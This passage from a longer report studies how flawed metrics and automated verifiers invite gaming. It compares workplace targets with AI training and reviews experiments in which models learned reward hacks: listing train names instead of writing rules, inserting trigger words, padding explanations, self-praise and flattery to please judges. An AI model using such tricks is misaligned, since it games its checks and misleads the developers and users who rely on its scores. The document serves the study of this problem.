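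The example also shows that a metric can create pressure without money attached. Meta's staff had put themselves under that pressure. A developer who publishes a leaderboard of AI models may put the same pressure on the companies that make them, even without offering a prize.

### Clear goals, undistorted metrics and known processes

Case studies can suggest which features matter, but cases differ in many ways. *The use of performance measurement systems in the public sector* (2014), by Speklé and Verbeeten, tested the question more directly by surveying public organisations. It combines three features into one property, contractibility: whether the goals are clear, whether managers can choose metrics that don't distort the work, and whether they know and control the process that turns effort into results. The third feature resembles one in Ouchi's and Hofstede's classifications of organisations,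 how well the process is understood.

Speklé and Verbeeten expected the effects of performance measurement to depend on both contractibility and how managers use the numbers. They distinguished between using metrics as incentives and using them to explore, which means looking for problems and new ideas. An ambulance service could tie its manager's job to the share of calls answered within eight minutes, or it could use the same figure to find out which districts need another depot, in which case the manager would gain nothing by altering the recorded times.

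Speklé later summarised the evidence on the Dutch public sector. According to Nyenrode Business University, where he is a professor, he says that performance measurement systems often make work performance worse, and that managers can benefit from them only by paying closer attention to how they use the information in their own circumstances. A later study of the city administration in Mashhad, Iran, *بررسی نقش قراردادپذیری در سیستم ارزیابی عملکرد*, tested the same hypotheses and reported no relationship between contractibility and organisational performance. The idea is plausible but has little direct support. It is also hard to separate cause from effect in a survey, since managers may turn to strict targets because their organisation is already doing badly.

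The cases in this section suggest that the three parts of contractibility don't matter equally. The ratings in the next table are judgments based on the studies, not measurements.

| Case | Clear goal | Undistorted metric | Known process | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windscreens | Yes | Mostly, because installers paid for faults | Yes | Output rose |
| Factory work in Fujian | Yes | No, it left out defects | Yes | Output and defects both rose |
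| English waiting times | Yes for waits, less so for care as a whole | Partly | Partly | Waits fell, with gaming and some serious harm |
| AI token counts | No | No | No | Employees inflated their usage |

The factories had clear goals and simple, well-understood jobs, but quality still fell among the workers on flat wages. The factories lacked Safelite's way of making faults count. Comparing Safelite with the five firms in Fujian can't prove that an undistorted metric matters most, but it shows that the other two features are not enough.

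### People and AI systems under the same pressure

People limit the damage that bad metrics do in ways that developers can't take for granted in AI systems. Many people don't exploit a metric's weaknesses even when they could. Bevan and Hood describe a London hospital that twice drew attention to its own poor results in heart and lung transplants, and stopped operating before the government withdrew its status as a transplant centre. Another hospital made no attempt to hide very high death rates among children after heart surgery. In the Fujian factories, workers on a flat wage had no financial reason to avoid defects, but they still took enough care for a quantity bonus to be able to reduce it.

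Such restraint can wear away. Bevan and Hood compare the process to bad money driving out good. Managers who report honestly see others rewarded for gaming, and learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. People take time to change, and some never do. Reinforcement learning has no similar built-in delay, because each time a trick succeeds, the model immediately becomes more likely to repeat it, whatever good habits it started with.

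Gaming a target also takes effort, which limits how much people do it. They have to notice the weakness, work out how to exploit it and keep doing so alongside the rest of the job, usually at some risk of being caught. A coding agent in training doesn't get bored and can make more attempts in a day than an installer makes in a career. Once it has learned a trick, every copy of the model has too. In England, each trust had to find its own way to game the ambulance target, and there was evidence of altered times in only a third of them.

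People also look ahead, which can help or hurt. In Soviet industry, managers who could easily have exceeded a production target often held back, because planners would raise the next year's target to match. An ordinary training algorithm has no reason to hold back, although a model capable of reasoning about its own training might. Looking ahead helped at Safelite, where installers worked carefully because they expected to pay for breakages later. A model learns from a penalty only if it receives one during training. If users discover a fault months after release, the model doesn't learn from it until the developer uses it to train the next version.

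On the other hand, developers can study AI systems far more easily than employers can study staff. Hong and colleagues had to swap groups of workers, keep their inspectors secret and allow for the effect of a letter to workers, since encouragement alone raised output by 9.4% over the baseline. A developer can train two copies of the same model on different rewards, give both the same thousand tasks and compare the results, without contact between the copies or a letter from management affecting their behaviour.

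Developers can also keep a complete record of what a system does. NHS inspectors had to rely on visits, chance discoveries and records that hospitals supplied. According to research that Bevan and Hood cite, inspectors of nursing homes in the United States and Australia rarely finished a visit without a useful tip from staff. A developer can search every command that a coding agent has run for changes to test files. If the agent has learned a bad habit, the developer can return to an earlier version of the model and retrain it with a different reward, whereas a hospital can't restore the habits its staff had before the targets.

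These advantages help only when someone has a better check than the metric. The inspectors in Fujian could catch careless work because anyone who looked closely could recognise a missing label or a badly folded instruction sheet. If they had only recounted the boxes, they would have concluded that the bonus had worked perfectly.

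## Are clear outputs and automatic checks enough?

Coding and mathematics have clearer outputs than most other work, and people often have a better way to check them than the metric. A maintainer can read a change that passed the tests, and a mathematician can rework a problem whose answer key looks wrong. Researchers have used such checks to measure how often automatic scoring goes wrong in both fields. They have also trained models on flawed scores to see what happens.

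### What maintainers reject

To study merge decisions, METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 issues. They knew that the changes had passed tests but not whether a person or a model had written them. METR asked them to decide as they normally would, but to overlook missing tests.

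Maintainers' decisions are partly subjective, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR treated that rate as a full score, so a model would score 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its changes. On this scale, scores based on maintainers' decisions were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than scores based on the tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

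Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the issue, and others fixed it but broke something else. In these cases the tests had accepted code that didn't work. Other changes worked but were too long or ignored the project's standards, which the tests don't measure.

The mix of these faults varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced many more changes that passed both the tests and the maintainers' review than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but it also produced more that passed the tests without fixing the issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. The models' developers could therefore still improve qualities the tests don't measure, although the study can't show how they did it.

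METR doesn't claim that AI agents are unable to satisfy maintainers, and it thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. Each model had one attempt and no chance to revise, whereas human contributors usually respond to comments. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks their projects normally run. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so later ones may do better.

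There is only weak evidence that the gap is growing. Scores based on maintainers' decisions rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available when they were released, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

A smaller study, METR's *Research Update*, suggests that passing tests is weak evidence of quality in the rest of a change. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of its changes and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but their documentation and formatting were about as bad as in the 11 that had failed, though four changes are too few to prove much. These four still had some value, since METR estimated that a person could make them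 ready to merge in 26 minutes on average, while the original maintainers had needed 1.3 hours for a typical task.

### Mistakes in tests and answer keys

METR mostly reviewed changes that had passed the tests, so its study could find errors the tests had accepted but few correct changes they had rejected. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an OpenAI audit that focused on failures instead. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems, out of 500, that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of those 138 problems.

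In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description didn't mention, so a solution that gave the function another name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. For example, one description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

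METR had maintainers review a few changes that failed the tests, and found a valid change for only 1 of 27 issues. The two results are compatible because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, where overly strict tests are most likely. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark.

Overly strict tests make AI systems look less capable than they are, and they also change what a high score means. If all the flawed problems were impossible to solve honestly, the best possible score would be about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%. Beyond that point, a model could gain mainly by already knowing what the tests required. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that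 it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. All the models that OpenAI examined, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions.

OpenAI therefore recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. An automatic filter flagged 286 of its 731 tasks. OpenAI then had AI agents and a researcher review the flagged tasks, which led to a count of 200 broken tasks, while a separate group of engineers counted 249. By then the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if only 200 tasks were broken, a model with that pass rate must have passed at least 56 of them.

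Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, but the review by AI agents and a researcher found it in only 4.1%. Incomplete fixes may be easier to miss because people notice when a strong model fails repeatedly but have no reason to look further when it passes. Models can also pass by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

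Checking a mathematical answer against a key is even simpler than running tests, but the key has to be right. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished problems, most of which would take a specialist hours. Epoch AI, the research organisation that made it, had experts review every problem and estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about 1 in 20 contained errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) put the figure at 42%. According to the list of changes in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

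Models scored higher on the corrected set, but their ranking stayed similar. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that writes about AI, infers that the old version had been marking correct answers wrong. This is plausible, because when the answer key is wrong, every correct answer is marked wrong, while a wrong answer is marked correct only if it happens to match the key. The old scores therefore ranked the models reasonably well but were a poor measure of how much mathematics any of them could do.

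### Which way a check errs

Checkers that use answer keys tend to reject correct answers, whereas tests tend to accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that programs that compare a mathematical answer with a key are right at least 99% of the time when they accept an answer, but accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. They often reject a correct answer because of a trivial difference, such as "1/2" where the key has "0.5". Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten correct answers.

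Program tests more often accept wrong work, because a few examples leave much of a program's behaviour unchecked. When researchers made the test suite of one coding benchmark 80 times larger, pass rates fell by up to 29%. Another study sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified and, for 28.5% of them, found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests.

There are exceptions in both fields. One mathematics checker accepted any answer that was off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more. When language models wrote new tests to repair weak test suites, 61.9% of those tests rejected the correct solution. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on its type.

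### Random errors mostly slow learning

Suppose a verifier accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *r* of correct ones, entirely at random. A wrong answer then earns an average reward of *a*, and a correct one earns 1 − *r*. The difference is

*J* = 1 − *a* − *r*.

In a common form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the training algorithm compares each answer with other answers to the same question. The model therefore learns from *J*, the share of correct answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, *J* is 0.7. Correct answers still earn more reward on average, so the model learns the right thing, only more slowly. If *J* is zero, the model has nothing to learn from, and if it is negative, training favours wrong answers.

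Models can sometimes tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. The model's score on a mathematics benchmark still rose from about 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when all the rewards were right. But a model from another family collapsed when they reversed only 30%. Slower learning can also mean a worse final model when the training budget is fixed.

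Errors that depend on something in the answer can be far more harmful. In another experiment, the verifier accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to include the word, and its true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When the trigger for acceptance was instead "Certainly" at the start of the answer, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

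The damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger brought and how often the model used it before training. A low error rate at the start does not prevent this damage, as with the essay grader who gives full marks for a certain phrase.

Gupta and Joshi warn that this evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

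### A trick that works on every task

Researchers planted the word "python" as a trigger, but models can also find weaknesses that nobody planted. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles about trains. The model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to write a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A program accepts the rule if it sorts every train correctly.

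The program also accepts a list that names the eastbound trains. The list contains no rule, so it would be useless for any other train. To catch this, Helff and colleagues give every train and car a new name and apply the same output again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails.

They trained two copies of a model with 7 billion parameters for about 500 steps, using the original check to reward the first copy and the check with new names to reward the second. In the first copy, the scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the original score kept climbing while the score with new names levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart, with a maximum reward of 10. In the second copy, the gap stayed close to zero.

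Both checks were automatic and exact, and applied to the same clear output. They differed only in whether the output had to work for trains with other names. A single pair of runs on one kind of puzzle can't show how common reward hacking is, but it does show that a clear output and an exact, automatic check are not enough to prevent it. The first 250 steps showed no sign of the problem, so a clean early training record doesn't rule out reward hacking later.

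Helff and colleagues also tested released models on 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, listed trains on 184 of the 250 hardest, while the full GPT-5 did so on only four of the 1,000. GPT-5 mini never listed trains when set to reason briefly, but did so more than 80 times when set to reason at length. The open model Olmo 3 never listed trains, but its successor Olmo 3.1, which had a longer course of reinforcement learning, did so 13 times.

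None of the models they classed as trained without RLVR used the trick, so they conclude that only models trained with RLVR use it. This comparison is less convincing than the training experiment, because they had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and two models that were certainly trained with RLVR didn't use the trick either.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

A test suite that accepts wrong programs also makes the same mistake every time, so it might damage training too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested this with MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. Another project had written about 105 extra tests per exercise. Zhang trained a small coding model on 250 exercises, using the original tests as the reward in one group of five runs and the extra tests in another, with everything else the same. Zhang fixed the main predictions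 and the method of analysis before seeing the results.

The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward than those trained on the extra tests. Zhang then gave both groups exercises they hadn't trained on and scored their solutions with the extra tests. The group trained on the extra tests did only 0.20 points better, and a difference of more than 0.75 points was unlikely according to the statistical analysis. The leaky original tests had inflated the training score without measurably harming the models.

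Wrong programs that passed the original tests made up about 15% of rewarded answers at both the start and the end of training, so the models didn't learn to produce more of them. Untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 answers to each exercise and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts predicted quite well which exercises would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

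Even the larger test suite was imperfect. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs from the main model that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and judged only 48% of them to be wrong (uncertainty range 36% to 61%). In most other cases the extra tests were at fault, because they rejected correct code or used inputs that the exercise didn't allow.

These results are reassuring only for similar conditions. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, the exercises were short, and training ran for 400 steps. Training raised scores on new exercises by less than three points in either group, which suggests the optimisation pressure was mild. Zhang makes no claims about larger models or longer training.

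### When tasks share the same error

The two experiments may differ because listing the trains works on every puzzle, whereas a wrong program that passes three weak tests usually works on only one exercise. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this difference in how widely a trick works in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a setting small enough to calculate the probability of every possible answer.

Their model, which has about 100,000 parameters, learns to multiply the numbers from 2 to 9. There are 64 problems and 100 possible two-digit answers. For each problem, the verifier accepts the correct answer and one particular wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer, which did not change the verifier's error rate.

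Suppose the verifier accepts 17 for 6 × 7 but not for any of the other 63 problems. Whenever the model tries 17 on one of those 63, it gets no reward and training makes 17 less likely. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so this also makes 17 less likely for 6 × 7. If the verifier accepts 17 on every problem, training makes 17 more likely each time the model tries it.

| | Wrong answers as a share of accepted answers | Correct answers |
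|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8% | 44.1% |
| After training, each wrong answer accepted on one problem | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| After training, same wrong answer accepted on all 64 | 16.0% | 84.0% |

The last row averages ten runs that varied widely. In half of them the share of wrong answers ended below its starting level, but in one it reached 56%. The results also depended on the size of the training steps. With large steps, even a wrong answer that worked on only one problem became more common. But whenever training worked at all, the model ended with more accepted errors if many problems shared the same wrong answer. When the researchers gave each problem its own parameters, sharing a wrong answer across problems made almost no difference.

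Li and colleagues suggest that this may explain why earlier studies disagreed about how much harm an imperfect verifier does. It is still a hypothesis, because the model is much smaller than any language model in use, and Zhang's and Helff's experiments differ in many other ways. If it is right, developers should first fix the errors that a model can repeat across many tasks. In the multiplication experiment, true accuracy differed by up to 38 points between two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors.

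### Overrated answers and useless verdicts

A very inaccurate verifier can do less harm than a more accurate one. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a task whose true score a computer can calculate exactly. An access rule allows or blocks an action depending on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role, and the model has to explain which features decided the outcome. There are only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out the right explanation for each one.

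The true score is high only if an explanation cites most of the features that matter and few that don't. Suppose three features decide the outcome. An explanation that cites two of them and nothing else scores 0.8. One that cites all three along with five irrelevant ones scores about 0.55.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on several simplified versions of this score and recorded the true score, which started at 0.731, throughout training. One version checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the outcome. Another counted how many of the right features the model cited, without penalising extra ones. A third checked only whether the model gave the right decision. Before training, they also measured how often each version ranked the worse of two explanations higher.

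| Training reward | Wrong rankings before training | Score on that reward afterwards | True score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0% | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Cited features determine the outcome | 20.8% | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| No penalty for extra features | 13.2% | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Right decision only | 50.4% | 1.000 | 0.714 |

Training on the two rewards that did not penalize extra features led the model to cite more of them. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. The reward for the right decision was no better than chance at ranking explanations, but training on it did slightly less damage. Nearly every answer contained the right decision and earned the full reward, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 training steps.

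Random errors made the model learn less, but they didn't teach it to pad its explanations. When the researchers flipped each citation with a probability of 15%, the verifier ranked 14.3% of pairs wrongly, slightly more than the version with no penalty for extra features did. The number of wrong rankings therefore mattered less than whether the verifier overrated something the model could easily do more of.

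The reward for features that determine the outcome did some damage in all ten further runs with other models and settings, and in seven of them the damage was more than twice the standard error. The size of the damage varied, so the figures in the table aren't a reliable guide to the harm in other tasks. The experiment also covers only one kind of explanation.

### Proof by computer

Formal proof allows the strictest check. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows logically, so a model can't get a false step accepted by making it sound convincing. The checker also doesn't need an answer key or an expert to read each proof. Epoch AI describes expert review of proofs in ordinary language as extremely labour-intensive.

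But the checker confirms only that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, which may not be what its writer intended. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the person writing it in Lean forgets to require that the second number is prime, the proof is easy, because any such number is 2 plus whatever remains. Lean correctly accepts that proof, but it doesn't establish Goldbach's conjecture. If the person instead forgets the words "greater than 2", the statement is false, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. It then has no valid proof, so even a model that had solved the real problem would get no reward.

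Both kinds of mistake occur in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that reported 4,833 flaws in five formal mathematics benchmarks, including statements that are trivially true and statements that nobody can prove. Mechanical proofs have confirmed only 398 of these findings.

Formal proof still makes checking much easier. People need to judge a statement only once, before training begins, and a computer can then check any number of proofs of it. The statement is usually much shorter than the proofs, and optimisation can't change it if the model has no part in writing it.

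Some of this advantage disappears when AI also writes the statement. AI wrote 18 of the 68 statements in Epoch's benchmark of Lean problems. These 18 are fairly simple and have passed a first review, but Epoch warns that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain. In another system that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model translates answers into Lean and then tries to prove them. About 15% of the answers it accepts are wrong, although the proofs are valid. Even so, models trained with the help of such proofs did about as well as models trained on known correct answers.

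The same approach works for software if someone can state exactly what a program should do. Suppose a developer asks for a proof that a sorting program always returns a list in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, so the developer must also require that the result contain the same items as the input. Sorting needs only these two conditions, but a bug report for a large library seldom contains enough detail for a complete specification. The maintainers would first have to decide how the library should behave in every case the report doesn't mention.

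## What happens when quality is a matter of judgement?

For many tasks, nobody can write the complete specification that a formal proof needs. Examples include judging whether a child's fever is dangerous, commenting on a student's essay, and deciding which of two designs will be easier to maintain. Experts can often tell a good answer from a bad one, but no program can, and training needs far more judgements than experts have time to give. Developers therefore use one of three substitutes.

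| Substitute | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A prediction of which answer people would prefer | Faults that people don't notice, and preferences that the model predicts wrongly |
| Rubric scored by a model | Whether a judge model finds each listed feature in the answer | Anything not on the list, and the judge's mistakes |
| Ranking by many users | How often visitors to a website choose one model's answer over another's | Faults that visitors can't see, and work unlike what they ask for |

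### Reward models

To build a reward model, a developer shows people pairs of answers to the same question and records which answer in each pair they prefer. The reward model learns to score answers so that the preferred ones tend to score higher. In the usual version, the difference between two scores determines the predicted preference. If the scores are equal, the model predicts that people will choose each answer half the time. If one answer scores a point higher, it predicts that people will choose that answer 73% of the time.

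People may prefer an answer that only looks good, as when a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball. The reward model may also mispredict what people prefer. Measuring this second error under optimisation would take an enormous number of human judgments, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced people with a large reward model. They defined the score from this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, as the goal. The gold model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used 90,000 of these choices to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, the proxy, and recorded how the gold score changed.

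They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* selection, the language model writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning. To measure optimisation pressure, they used the KL divergence, a number that shows how far the model's answers have moved from those of the starting model. For best-of-*n* it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, where log is the natural logarithm. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and the starting model's gold score is zero, the gold score closely followed

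*d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n*, and

*d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The constant *α* determines how steeply the score rises at first, and *β* determines how strongly it bends back down. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

For best-of-*n*, the slope of the curve is *α* − 2*βd*, so the curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), with height *α*²/(4*β*). With the invented values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, the peak is at *d* = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers.

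| Answers to choose from (*n*) | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The first ten answers bring most of the benefit. After the peak, the gold score falls slowly because *d* grows slowly with *n*. In the experiments, the proxy score kept rising after the gold score began to fall, so it did not show the decline.

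Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, so they withstood more optimisation. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. If the proxy's errors had been independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would have kept rising, as in the theorems on light-tailed errors. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal failure, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

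The results for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", illustrate this. Among the first 10 answers, the proxy gave its highest score to "A sponge". Among the first 100, it gave its highest score to a description of a tornado, at 0.90 compared with 0.23 for the sponge. The gold model scored the tornado at −0.34 and the sponge at 0.48. But among 30,000 answers, the proxy gave its highest score to a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model is itself an imperfect measure of quality, so the curves show how a small reward model's scores diverge from a large one's, which may differ from how they diverge from people's judgements.

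Some training methods adjust a language model directly to people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits results from these methods, with the goal measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse, so longer answers do not fully explain over-optimisation.

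Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for the effect of more data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 choices made by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The highest gold score that best-of-*n* could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of choices. The same pattern appeared when noise changed about a third of the choices. For the smallest reward model, the plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is very slow.

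If the peak were proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the amount of data, increasing the data a hundredfold, from 3,000 choices to 300,000, would raise it by only about a quarter. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let the KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. They have not yet tested this with human preferences or by training a language model against the reward models.

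### Rubrics

A reward model gives one number for overall quality, and it is hard to see what that number is based on. A rubric breaks quality into a list of weighted criteria, and a language model judges which ones an answer meets. For the question about fever, a rubric might give 5 points for saying when to call a doctor, 3 for warning against aspirin and 2 for asking the child's age. An answer that meets the first two criteria gets a reward of 0.8.

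The main argument for rubrics is that people can read and correct them. A doctor can add a symptom they think is missing, and a developer can see which criterion the judge wrongly gave credit for. Rubrics also allow reinforcement learning in fields without answer keys. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions. Its score on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, rose from 42.8 to 47.4. This supports the use of rubrics, though HealthBench also scores answers by rubric and so may miss the same flaws. The model's score on a separate writing test fell from 4.5 to 4.1.

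A rubric reward is only as reliable as the judge that applies it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical and science questions. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, as the judge, and others used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but more expensive. A panel of three stronger models from different companies then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. When checked against the grades of human experts in medicine and science, the panel's members scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both undeserved and missing credit, which is about how well human graders agree with each other.

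Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the model had just begun to get credit for and counted how many of these credits all three panel members rejected.

| Judge used in training | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 83% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76% | 63%, rising to 75% |
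| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weaker judge, the model was mostly learning how to get credit it didn't deserve. The reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, it was still improving when training ended. Agreement with the panel before training indicated which judge would be more reliable during training, but a judge that was right roughly five times in six still failed badly.

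The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. Sometimes a criterion required two things and the judge gave credit when the answer met only one. The judges also credited claims that the answer only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. Splitting a criterion such as "mentions the dose and explains why it matters" into two might prevent some mistakes of the first kind.

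When comparing two judges, it helps to look at how the gap between their scores changes during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a judge that is always a little more generous gives scores that are higher by the same amount throughout. A widening gap is better evidence that the model is learning to please the judge used in training.

Wang and colleagues built weaknesses into a judge to study how a model finds them. The judge gave a bonus to answers that contained certain words, used a set format, ended with a blessing or praised themselves. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the rewarded feature already occurred more often in good answers than in bad ones. Training on the real criteria was already making such features more common, which would explain the earlier start. A feature can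 therefore look harmless in existing data because it accompanies good work, yet be the first that a model exploits.

The damage varied. On HealthBench, the model that learned to praise itself ended at 36.1, well below the untrained model's 42.8. The model that learned to use the favoured words ended at 44.4, and the one that learned to add blessings ended at 43.2. Both scores were slightly better than the untrained model's but worse than that of the model trained without a bonus.

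### When the judge is right and the rubric is not

A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the untrained model's answers with those of the medical model trained with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

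On a seven-point scale, the panel without rubrics rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The answers had become longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. It is much easier to list what a good medical answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead someone. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, rewarding the listed features displaced the avoidance of faults, which the rubrics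 barely covered. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this evidence is correlational, and they have not tested whether giving more weight to avoiding faults would fix the problem.

Both verdicts also come from models. The panel may dislike long answers when it has no rubric. HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians, showed an improvement, but about three quarters of the weight in its rubrics is also for including things, so HealthBench may miss the same faults. Doctors comparing the two sets of answers without a rubric would provide better evidence than either verdict.

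This is a reason to change what rubrics contain and how developers use them, but not necessarily to abandon them. In both subjects, the stronger judge greatly reduced the loss of overall quality, from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science. Without a rubric, developers would need another reward, and a single score for overall quality would make it harder to find out what had gone wrong.

### Votes from many users

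The third substitute is a public vote. On Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing language models, a user writes a question, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. Users ask a wide variety of questions, and a famous name doesn't affect the vote because the models are anonymous.

The votes measure which answer visitors like at the time. A visitor who asks about an unfamiliar subject may choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one. Approval can also reward flattery, as OpenAI found with an update to GPT-4o in 2025. Visitors to the site may also want different things than a hospital or law firm would. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that developers can fit their models too closely to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

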